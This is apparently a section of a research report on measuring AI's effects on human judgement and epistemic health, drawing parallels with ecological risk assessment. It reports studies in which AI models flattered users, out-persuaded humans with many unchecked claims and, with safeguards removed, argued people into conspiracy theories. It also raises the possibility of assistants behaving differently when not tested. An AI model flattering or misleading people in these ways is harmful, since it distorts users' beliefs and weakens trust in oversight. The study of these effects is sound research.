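The entry for duration is strict because a public body may act on a single bad recommendation for years. But each practitioner in the trial worked for only about an hour, so the results cannot show whether analysts become more deferential with months of use or learn to challenge recommendations. The entry for area prevents a compliant department from going unnoticed when its results are averaged with those of a cautious one. The trial studied individuals, so it did not measure how departments differ.

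Testing the 10-point limit would take a much larger trial. It would need four groups of decisions, with an AI or human adviser who leans towards one option or the other. With the same error rates as in the bee illustration (5% significance and 80% power), and with opinion on each option split about evenly, the number of decisions in each group is

n = 4 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 784

That makes 3,136 decisions in total. If each analyst makes four reserved decisions, the trial needs 784 analysts, almost sixteen times as many as Herdağdelen and colleagues recruited. In practice it would need more, because four decisions by the same person are not independent. A 20-point limit would reduce the number to 196, but it would also tolerate twice as much deference, so it would be better to look for a cheaper test.

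## Candidate endpoints for epistemic health

Epistemic health covers what individuals believe, how well institutions check claims and what information the public can find. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Epistemic health may therefore be no easier to measure than autonomy, even though many of the questions people ask chatbots have a right answer, unlike the choice facing the analysts who followed an AI agent's lean.

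### The believer, the checker and the shared stock of information

Suppose a rumour spreads that a town's tap water contains lead. Each resident believes it, rejects it or isn't sure. The local newspaper sends a reporter to find out, and anyone can later look up her article, along with test results and forum posts. A good chatbot could use that article to give every resident the right answer while drawing away the readers whose money paid for the reporter. Nobody would then be left to investigate the next rumour.

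| Entity | Attribute | What an assessor could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Individual believer | Accuracy | Share of true and false statements a person judges correctly |
| Individual believer | Calibration | Gap between a person's confidence and how often they are right |
| Individual believer | Willingness to suspend judgement | How often a person says "I don't know" when they lack good grounds for an answer |
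| Checking institution | Detection of errors | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers or editors catch |
| Checking institution | Speed of correction | Days between the publication of an error and a visible, accurate correction |
| Shared stock of information | Accuracy | Share of sampled claims that survive a check |
| Shared stock of information | Diversity | Number of independent sources, and range of views on unsettled questions |
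| Shared stock of information | Renewal | Share of new questions that get a correct public answer |

Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy. A simple measure is

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI models' stated confidence with their accuracy. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points. An assessor also needs to know whether people are more confident when they are right, which the average gap doesn't show. Someone who is "70% sure" of every answer and right 70% of the time gets a perfect score of zero, but can't tell which answers to double-check.

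Suspension of judgement is a separate attribute because it concerns how people act when they are in doubt. For example, someone may be only 30% sure that two medicines are safe together and still take them.

Measures of diversity also need care. Five news sites that reprint one agency's story amount to one source. A site that denies that lead is toxic adds a view without leaving anyone better informed.

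### Five experiments on "I don't know"

The most direct evidence on suspending judgment comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Across five experiments, 3,132 participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model was wrong almost every time.

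In the trial of expert analysts, some may have followed the agent because its argument was good. Using wrong advice here removes that ambiguity, because there was nothing to gain from following it.

| Experiment | Participants | How the AI advice arrived | "I don't know", no payment: without AI → with AI | "I don't know", payment for accuracy: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | 36% → 6% | – |
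| 1b | 310 | On request, recorded | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | On request, recorded | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, recorded | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatically, recorded | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

The second experiment repeated the first with recorded answers because the live model had failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The last experiment imitated search engines that show an AI summary whether or not users want one, and the effect was just as large.

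Without payment, people who had AI advice answered correctly 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In Experiment 4, people without AI got 27% of the unpaid questions right, answered "I don't know" to 35%, and got 38% wrong. People with AI got 92% wrong. Of those 54 extra percentage points, 34 correspond to the fall in "I don't know" answers and 20 to the fall in correct answers, so some people evidently gave up answers they would have got right, in addition to answering wrongly where they would have said "I don't know".

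The scoring may slightly exaggerate the fall in accuracy. When a question asked what vehicle a character drives, the researchers accepted "a car", so a vague guess could count as correct, while anyone who copied the model's "2007 Fiat 500" was wrong.

Only Experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Using AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 when nobody was paid, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when accuracy earned money. Among unpaid participants, those without AI were about 30% confident and 28% correct, so on average they were almost perfectly calibrated, while those with AI were 76% confident and 10% correct.

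In the paid conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". These sums were small, but so was the base payment of £0.30. In Experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the stakes, people with access to AI asked for its advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27), and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would blunt the effect of money on suspension, but it did not do so significantly in any of the three experiments that tested this. Money made people somewhat more willing to admit ignorance with or without AI, but most of the gap between the two groups remained. The researchers infer that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their ability to do so.

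These payments also give a standard for how often people should answer "I don't know". A guess pays off on average only if it has a better than even chance of being right. In Experiment 2, paid participants without AI answered 33% of questions correctly and 46% wrongly, so the typical participant would have lost money. Unaided people already guess too much, so an assessor should not treat their rate of "I don't know" as ideal. That rate also varied from 17% to 44% across unpaid groups given the same six questions. It was lowest where the researchers also asked for confidence ratings, which may have encouraged guessing.

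### What planted errors reveal about ordinary use

These experiments show how people respond when an AI system is wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens. Even the six film questions are no longer reliably hard for AI systems. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried them on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about the vehicle wrong but often answered the others correctly.

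A fall in "I don't know" answers is not a harm in itself, because its effect depends heavily on the assistant's error rate. In the unpaid results without AI from Experiment 3, people got about 280 in 1,000 questions right, declined 320 and got 400 wrong. If others simply repeated the answers of an assistant that is right 95% of the time, they would never say "I don't know", but they would get 950 right and only 50 wrong. They would give fewer false answers than people without AI as long as the assistant was right more than 60% of the time. Real users would behave differently, and the 50 remaining errors would be the same for everyone who used the assistant.

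The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, goes too far when it classes the study as "a direct harm", because the experimenters arranged for the advice to be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues themselves note that nobody has tested whether suspension collapses as much when advice is usually correct.

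In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave varied whether the AI advice was right. Accurate advice helped people cope with time pressure and get more from incentives, while faulty advice reduced their accuracy in every condition. The experiments did not let people decline to answer, so they could not measure how advice affects willingness to decline.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can improve calibration. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who worked on biology problems with AI were better calibrated than those who worked without it, although both groups were overconfident. But *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect on calibration seems to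 depend on the task and on how the system presents its answers, so a single figure for AI's effect on overconfidence would not mean much.

### Persuasion and the accuracy of beliefs

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the safety report that AI-written content could match human writing in experiments on influence. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In typed conversations about British policy questions, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them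 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's persuasive advantage apparently comes from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

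A changed opinion about policy is neither healthy nor unhealthy in itself, since people ought to respond to arguments. Listeners' inability to tell when the facts were wrong is more worrying for an assessor. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. An earlier project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the most persuasive models were also disproportionately less accurate. It involved nearly 77,000 participants and 91,000 dialogues, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

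When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift that AI had produced had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A duration limit therefore matters a great deal for this kind of harm, although 1.9 points from a single conversation could still add up if people have such conversations every week.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring accuracy. Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue for or against it. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the named theories as false.

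| Model and instructions | Change in belief when AI argued for the theory | Change when AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

In the first two experiments, AI arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than AI arguing for it, though it produced very large changes of mind more often. Adding one instruction reduced the harm by about two-thirds and preserved most of the benefit. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Corrections also worked in the first experiment, where people who then learned that the AI had misled them, and saw its false claims rebutted, ended up 5.8 points less convinced than before they started. Outside a laboratory, people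 would not usually receive such an immediate correction.

In these experiments the researchers told the AI which side to take. The results are much more reassuring when people use a chatbot to look something up. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with internet search in randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost the same amount with either tool. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this held for all four political issues, even when the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more persuasive. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found much the same in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more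 than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

The two sets of results are consistent. Chatbots can mislead people when someone sets them up to do so, but they tend to inform people who ask ordinary questions. To estimate the net effect on a population, an assessor would need to know how often each situation occurs. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 3–4% of the conversations in two large chat logs involved politics, mostly as practical tasks. That gives a rough idea of exposure, but an assessor cannot tell from logs of users' questions how often an operator has given the chatbot a hidden aim.

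### Whether ideas are narrowing, or only wording

A society whose members all know the same things can be fragile, even if each of them is accurate. Several experiments suggest that AI makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises one by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more similar to each other. It also summarises an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which found that style converged while the core content stayed the same.

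Wording and ideas are hard to separate in prose. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, so the distinction matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) separated wording from ideas by studying code from 61,565 submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. One measure compared the programs' text, and another compared what the programs were designed to do.

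The text converged after ChatGPT came out, but Burtch found no significant convergence in approach. One sign of convergence was the choice of "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's results repeatable. Programmers had long favoured 42, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and by May 2026, 91.9% of submissions that set a seed used it. Variable names and routines for loading data also grew more alike, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. However, contests with more AI-written comments had slightly less varied approaches by one of Burtch's two measures, an association about half as strong as the one for text.

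Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025, when about 35% of new sites were wholly or partly AI-generated. As AI text increased, websites became less diverse in meaning and more cheerful in tone. But the paper's abstract, quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2026), reports no significant fall in stylistic diversity or factual accuracy.

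Burtch's explanation for the code may account for both results. People's choices stay diverse where they tell the AI what they want, and converge where they leave the decision to it. A Kaggle contestant has a strong reason to pick her own method, because copying everyone else won't win. Someone who asks for fifty articles to fill a travel site may leave even the subjects to the model. If this is right, the attribute to watch is the diversity of the decisions people leave to AI, and those decisions will differ between fields.

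Convergence can also be beneficial, as when every hospital adopts the same effective way of washing hands. An endpoint should therefore cover only unsettled questions, such as which hypotheses a field is testing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who used AI had three to five times the output and citations, while science as a whole covered fewer topics. Each scientist had a reason to use AI, even if the field was worse off in some way as a result.

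### Public knowledge sites and the people who check

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free, is the standard example of a knowledge commons that AI is depleting. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examined over two million questions from 2020 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the number of easy questions fell sharply, especially in subjects with plenty of existing data, while difficult questions became more common.

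A count of posts would show a decline, but not how much public knowledge was lost. If a chatbot answers a beginner's question that the site had already answered many times, very little is lost at first. The loss may come later, if answering easy questions was how newcomers became experts on the site. An endpoint that measures the renewal of public knowledge would avoid this ambiguity. One example is the share of problems with newly released software that get a correct public answer within a month.

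Other sites have changed in different ways. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that views of articles resembling ChatGPT's writing fell relative to views of other articles. The comparison helps rule out a general decline in interest, but a drop in views doesn't show that any knowledge was lost. *Good Question! The Effect of Positive Feedback on Contributions* (2026) cites work showing that Reddit's programming communities, which have stronger social ties, had no drop comparable to Stack Overflow's. It also describes photographers on the image site Unsplash who uploaded less, or left, after their pictures went into a dataset for training AI. They were apparently reacting to how others used their work, not to a smaller audience.

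Evidence on institutions that check claims is even thinner. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* argues that AI-written peer reviews are already changing the criteria that reviewers apply to scientific papers, including papers written without AI. Burtch cites Gartenberg and colleagues, who analyzed one major journal and argue that pressure to publish may now produce more papers with worse writing on fewer topics. Neither finding shows whether reviewers miss more errors than before. A journal could measure this by slipping papers with known mistakes into its normal queue every year, if its reviewers agreed in advance to occasional tests. Nobody seems to have yearly results of this kind from before ChatGPT.

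### Three popular stand-ins

Most public discussion relies on cruder measures, probably most often the share of text written by AI. Estimates of this share depend heavily on method. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* notes that raw detector counts show a substantial amount of AI text even before commercial language models existed, because detectors make mistakes. The share also does not distinguish a spam farm from a nurse who used AI to tidy her English, and it counts a page that nobody opens as much as one with a million readers. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant fall in factual accuracy as the share rose.

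Surveys that ask people whether they believe a list of false claims have a different fault. A cynic who rejects everything gets a perfect score. If the list has ten true statements and ten false ones, a better measure is

discernment = share of true statements believed − share of false statements believed

On this measure, someone who disbelieves all twenty statements scores zero, as does someone who believes them all. Luettgau and colleagues used both true and false statements, which let them show that chatbots informed people rather than merely making them doubtful. The measure still misses some deception, because a selection of true facts can mislead. When Costello and colleagues told an AI to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, just 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, but belief in the theories still rose.

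Trust in the media is a useful measure of epistemic health only when considered alongside how reliable the media are. Commentators usually treat a fall in trust as bad news, but readers ought to trust a newspaper less if it starts to invent stories. The same is true of AI. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of one. If higher trust counted as better epistemic health, the first group would appear to have benefited more.

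Less trust in AI is no better as a goal. Participants did better on the film questions by distrusting the AI, but in the British trials someone who refused to believe either the chatbot or the search results would have learned nothing. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that participants read before an AI tried to change their beliefs. Such a warning could protect people by making them more careful or by making them dismiss everything an AI tells them. Only a test that includes accurate advice can distinguish these effects.

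Trust is healthy when people trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones, so neither a rise nor a fall in average trust is healthy by itself. A reader who rates their trust in a careful newspaper at 8 out of 10 and in a rumour site at 3 is in a better position than one who gives both 8 or both 3, although the reader who gives both 8 has the highest average trust.

### An endpoint for suspension of judgement

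Simply counting "I don't know" answers would likewise reward people who never commit to anything. The draft endpoint below is therefore the rate at which people decline to answer when the AI is wrong, minus the rate at which they decline when it is right.

| Part | Draft entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Adults who ask an AI assistant whether their medicines are safe together | **Unsupported**: the five experiments tested online participants on film details |
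| Attribute | Rate of "I don't know" when the assistant is wrong, minus the rate when it is right | Partial: the experiments measured only the first rate |
| Magnitude | At most 10 percentage points lower than among people who use a search engine without AI answers | **Unsupported** |
| Duration | A larger gap may last two months after a major change to the assistant | **Unsupported** |
| Area | Each language separately | **Unsupported** |

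Medicines suit this endpoint because "I don't know" is a useful answer when the person can ask a pharmacist. The test should use questions that few people can answer unaided, or it would penalise someone who spots the assistant's error and gives the right answer from her own knowledge. It should also let people open the assistant's sources, since they need some clue about which answers to doubt. The assistant can also provide a clue by expressing uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine introduced its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and were more accurate.

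The endpoint compares AI with a search engine because most people would otherwise use one, whereas the participants without AI in the film experiments had no tool. Like the limit for analysts, the 10-point limit is a placeholder until someone estimates how many people take a dangerous combination of medicines for each point lost. The two months give users time to learn where a new version fails, but all five experiments were single sessions, so they cannot show whether people learn this or just grow more trusting. Separate limits for each language would stop good results in English from hiding poor ones in Welsh.

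The hardest part of the test is choosing how often the assistant should be wrong. If a real assistant errs on 5% of these questions, each participant would have to ask about 120 of them to see six errors. Experimenters could save time by planting errors in half the answers, but participants would soon notice that the assistant was unreliable and become more careful than they are at home. A more realistic design would give each person a few questions over several weeks and rarely plant an error, which the experimenters would correct before anyone acted on it.

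## Inferring the protected value from a substitute measure

A trial with planted errors would show how some volunteers respond to wrong advice about medicines, but the endpoint covers everyone who asks an AI assistant such questions at home. Ecologists face a wider gap, because they usually must draw conclusions about a whole river from a few days of laboratory data on a few species. They also know a good deal about how such conclusions go wrong, because some of them have checked their conclusions in the rivers.

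### From "integrity" to tests on eight families

The most familiar laboratory result is the LC50, the concentration of a chemical that kills half the test animals within a set time, usually two to four days. EPA uses LC50s to set national water quality criteria, which limit how much of a pollutant water may contain. *Guidelines for Deriving Numerical National Water Quality Criteria* (Stephen, Mount and colleagues, 1985) describes the ideal method as adding different amounts of the pollutant to many clean lakes and rivers to find the highest concentration that does no unacceptable harm. Since nobody can do that, EPA's method tries to provide the same protection using laboratory tests.

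The legal goal is the "integrity" of the nation's waters. EPA turned this into a target of protecting 99% of the individuals in 95% of the species. Assessors need short-term tests on animals from at least eight families, including the salmon family, a second family of fish, an insect, and open-water and bottom-dwelling crustaceans. Each test gives an LC50, the concentration that kills half the animals. Assessors average the LC50s within each genus (a group of closely related species) and rank the genera by sensitivity. From the ranking they estimate the fifth-percentile LC50. Only the most sensitive 5% of genera would have a lower LC50.

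With only eight genera, the fifth percentile lies outside the data. The method places each genus at

percentile = rank ÷ (number of genera + 1)

so the most sensitive of eight is at 1/9, or about the 11th percentile. The assessors have to extend the trend among the four most sensitive genera downwards. If those four had LC50s of 10, 20, 40 and 80 micrograms per litre, the formula would put the fifth percentile at about 4.7. Half the animals in a genus at that percentile would still die at 4.7, so the assessors divide by two and get a short-term limit of about 2.3.

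Assessors set the long-term limit using fewer tests. They compare short and long tests on animals from at least three families. If long exposure does harm at a tenth of the concentration that kills quickly, they divide the fifth-percentile value by ten.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| "Integrity" becomes the survival, growth and reproduction of fish, invertebrates and algae | A chemical that spares these attributes also spares the rest of the ecosystem |
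| Eight families represent all aquatic animals | The tested animals cover the range of sensitivity in a natural community |
| The limit starts from the fifth percentile | The community can tolerate harm to its most sensitive twentieth |
| Assessors halve that value | Half the LC50 spares most animals in a sensitive genus |
| Three families supply the ratio between short and long tests | Other families have a similar ratio |
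| Laboratory results apply to rivers | Animals that also face predators, parasites and other pollutants respond like animals in a tank |
| The limits apply to averages over one hour or four days | Brief peaks within those periods do no extra harm |
| Pollution may exceed a limit about once in three years | The ecosystem recovers in between |

Stephen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these steps have little support. They chose 5% because other fractions gave limits that "seemed too high or too low" compared with the data. They had few studies of recovery, and the recovery times ranged from six weeks to more than ten years. They also expect some harm at the long-term limit, possibly including slightly worse growth or survival in a commercially important fish. The limit marks where harm becomes unacceptable, which is a higher concentration than where harm begins.

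Limits are also hard to check in real rivers, because most monitoring programmes can detect only a fall of more than 20% in the number of species or animals. Stephen and colleagues conclude that a modest field study can sometimes show that a limit is too lax, but only a very good one can show that it is strict enough.

### From dead animals to a population

A population exposed to a chemical at its LC50, the concentration that kills half the animals in an acute test, may shrink by much more or much less than half. In *How Closely Do Acute Lethal Concentration Estimates Predict Effects of Toxicants*, Stark (2005) kept populations of the water flea *Daphnia pulex* for ten days at the LC50 of six insecticides and eight adjuvants, substances farmers add to sprays to make them work better. One insecticide left a population 91% as large as an untreated one, two others left 29% and less than 1%,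 and the remaining three killed all the fleas. Seven of the eight adjuvants also killed all the fleas.

Part of the mismatch arises because these LC50s were for two days of exposure and the populations were exposed for ten. An LC50 also doesn't measure what happens to the survivors. They may have more offspring than usual because there is more food for each of them, or hardly any because the chemical has injured them.

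Biologists can include the survivors by recording how long females live and how many daughters they have, then calculating how fast the population would grow. Stark, Sugayama and Kovaleski (2007), in *Why demographic and modeling approaches should be adopted*, give figures for pea aphids exposed to an insecticide with an LC50 of 27 milligrams per litre.

| Concentration (mg per litre) | Daughters per female | Population growth per day |
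|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | +31% |
| 20 | 15 | +26% |
| 40 | 3 | +16% |
| 60 | 1 | −8% |

At 20 mg, below the LC50, the aphids lost four-fifths of their offspring, which a test that counts only deaths would miss. Their population still grew almost as fast as before, presumably because aphids breed so young that their first few daughters account for most of the growth. Even at 40 mg, well above the LC50, the population grew by 16% a day. Neither the deaths nor the lost offspring alone would have been a good guide to population growth. But this method takes much more time and money than a two-day test.

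Species also differ in which losses they can afford. A simple model makes this clear. It counts only females and assumes that the young breed in the following year:

yearly growth factor = adult survival + (offspring per adult × juvenile survival)

A factor of 1.05 means that the population grows by 5% a year. Two imaginary species both grow at this rate. In the long-lived one, 95% of adults survive each year, and each adult has 0.2 young on average, half of which survive. In the short-lived one, 20% of adults survive each year, and each adult has 3.4 young on average, a quarter of which survive.

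| | Long-lived species | Short-lived species |
|---|---|---|
| No pollution | 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.05 | 0.2 + 3.4 × 0.25 = 1.05 |
| Juvenile survival falls by a fifth | 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.03 | 0.2 + 3.4 × 0.2 = 0.88 |
| Adult survival falls by a fifth | 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 | 0.16 + 3.4 × 0.25 = 1.01 |

When a pollutant kills a fifth of the young that would have survived, the long-lived species still grows by 3% a year, while the short-lived one shrinks by 12%. The long-lived species could lose half its surviving young before it stopped growing, but the short-lived one could lose only about 6%. If the pollutant kills adults instead, the long-lived species is the one that declines. An assessor who knows only that a pollutant cuts juvenile survival by a fifth therefore can't tell whether a population is in danger.

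Stark, Banks and Vargas (2004), in *How risky is risk assessment*, compared seven real invertebrate species in a model. They imposed the same stress on each, either 50% mortality, a 50% cut in offspring or both, and calculated how far this delayed the population's growth. The delays differed substantially. Species that normally grow fast suffered less, which is a different effect from the one in the table, where both species grow equally fast. The reason is easiest to see if a population loses half its members once. It then takes

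delay = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

to make up the loss, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A species with a growth rate of 0.3 a day recovers in just over two days, and one with a rate of 0.03 needs 23.

These differences make common laboratory animals less reliable surrogates for rare ones. Banks, Ackleh and Stark, in *The Use of Surrogate Species in Risk Assessment*, found that all four surrogates they examined failed to predict what would happen to the legally protected species, in some cases when the toxicant reduced fecundity by only 15%. Some surrogates were reliable at one level of toxicity but not at another, so a surrogate that worked in one assessment might fail in the next.

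### What researchers found in the streams

European pesticide rules similarly infer that a concentration is safe if it is below a hundredth of the one that harms half the *Daphnia* or fish in a short test. Beketov, Kefford and colleagues (2013), in *Pesticides reduce regional biodiversity of stream invertebrates*, checked this against the insects and other invertebrates at 48 stream sites in Germany and France and 24 in southern Australia. They sorted the sites into three groups by how toxic the pesticides in the water would be to *Daphnia magna*. Reference sites were below 1/10,000 of the harmful concentration, slightly contaminated sites were between 1/10,000 and 1/100, and highly contaminated sites were above 1/100.

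Researchers find more species the longer they look, so Beketov and colleagues compared the groups at equal sampling effort. The highly contaminated European sites had 42% fewer species than the reference sites, and the Australian ones had 27% fewer families. The slightly contaminated European sites also had significantly fewer species and families, although their pesticide levels were all in the range that the rules treat as safe. The difference between slightly contaminated and reference sites was not significant in Australia.

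Streams with more pesticide might also have worse habitat or more fertiliser, so the researchers looked for other explanations. The missing animals were largely those that biologists already considered vulnerable to pesticides. Salinity in Australia was the only other water or habitat measurement that differed between the groups, and it showed no consistent trend.

The toxicologist Keith Solomon objected in Scientific American's *Pesticides Spark Broad Biodiversity Loss* that the sample was small and that the streams might represent the worst case. The statistics are also weaker for the slightly contaminated sites, because when Beketov and colleagues estimated how many species they would have found with unlimited sampling, only the highly contaminated group differed significantly from the others. They reply that animals so scarce that only exhaustive sampling would find them probably cannot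 sustain a population. They also measured only 21 pesticides in Germany and 10 in France. If others were present, some streams were more toxic than they appeared, and the problem may be the practice of judging chemicals one at a time rather than the limit for any single chemical.

A 2021 study of 101 small German streams by Matthias Liess and colleagues identified pesticides as the dominant cause of harm to vulnerable insects. According to Ecotox Blog's *Pesticides threaten vulnerable invertebrates in streams*, regulatory thresholds would have to be 5 to 40 times stricter, depending on the chemical, to protect these communities. Critics questioned whether the result was reproducible, so Nguyen, Schreiner and Schäfer reanalysed the data in *Robustness of pesticide and other environmental stressors as key drivers*. They initially got different estimates, partly because Liess and colleagues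 had used only 13 of the 18 explanatory variables in their paper without saying so.

Pesticide toxicity remained a key stressor whichever statistical method Nguyen and colleagues used. But farmland, nutrients and altered stream channels mattered more than the 2021 study had reported, and no stressor dominated. Schäfer also worked on the 2013 study, so this isn't a fully independent check. Pesticides probably harm stream life at levels that regulators have considered safe, but their share of the total damage remains unsettled. Researchers could discover this harm only by counting the animals in the streams, because the tank tests themselves had not gone wrong.

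### The matching chain for AI

People who assess AI make similar inferences when they use a test that is easy to run on a model to draw conclusions about people. They start with a score from simulated conversations, such as a HumanAgencyBench score, and infer how the assistant behaves in real use. From that they infer the effect on a user, and then on a group such as a profession or an electorate.

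*ChatBench* (2025), by Serina Chang, Ashton Anderson and Jake Hofman, compared AI models' accuracy on 396 questions from a standard benchmark with the accuracy of people who answered them with the models' help. The models' own accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the people using them. The researchers then trained a simulated user on some of the study's 7,336 real conversations. This raised the correlation between simulated and real results by more than 0.2 on questions not used in its training, so calibrating a simulation against people can improve it.

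For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Users often left out important details or did not take up a correct suggestion. Neither a medical exam benchmark nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so the figures are out of date, but newer models still depend on what users tell them.

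Simulation worked better in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut et al., 2025), which used simulated users to measure how often assistants behaved in humanlike ways, such as claiming to have feelings. In a separate experiment with 1,101 people, these behaviours predicted how humanlike real users thought the assistant was. Such impressions are easier to predict than medical outcomes because they depend mainly on what the assistant does. Autonomy is probably closer to the medical case, since it depends heavily on what users do with the reply.

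Researchers can test how an assistant's behaviour affects users by randomly assigning people to different versions. Myra Cheng and colleagues did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), after finding that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet rated its replies as better. The experiment with Turkish pupils similarly showed that the design of a maths tutor affected what they could later do alone. Both experiments measured effects soon after use, and Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions, not what happened to their relationships.

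| Inference | Assumption | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From simulated conversations to behaviour in real use | Simulated users resemble real ones, and the assistant behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Partly tested, with mixed results; untested for HumanAgencyBench |
| From behaviour in real use to the effect on a user | The behaviour causes a change that lasts | Tested for flattery and tutoring over short periods; largely untested over years |
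| From the effect on users to the effect on a group | Assessors know how individual changes combine | Untested for autonomy |
| From the score directly to the effect on a group | All of the above | Untested |

The last two rows matter because the growth model has a counterpart in the workplace. Suppose AI reduces by a fifth the share of trainees who learn to work unaided. In a profession where people stay for 30 years, most practitioners learned before AI arrived, so their average skill would hardly change at first. In a call centre that replaces most of its staff every year, the skill could become scarcer within two years. The same result in a trial of trainees would imply a quick loss in the call centre and a slow, easily overlooked loss in the profession.

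Testing each inference separately would not be enough either. Suppose the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.7 with behaviour in real use, behaviour has the same correlation with the effect on users, and that effect has the same correlation with the effect on the group. If each step depends only on the one before it, the score's correlation with the effect on the group is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

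and the score accounts for only about 12% of the differences between groups. If the steps are linked in other ways, it could be worse. Two correlations of 0.7 are mathematically compatible with no correlation at all between the first quantity and the third. This could happen if, for example, the assistants that score best also attract users who rely on them more. Researchers therefore also need studies that compare scores directly with outcomes in people.

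Such a study needs many assistants as well as many people. An experiment with three assistants gives only three points on a graph of score against outcome, even if 10,000 people take part. With three points, a correlation must be at least 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas with ten it must be at least 0.63. Bean, Payne and colleagues showed that high scores did not guarantee good results, but with three assistants they could not show whether higher scores go with better results. Developers could supply more points by letting researchers randomly assign consenting users to older and newer versions of an assistant.

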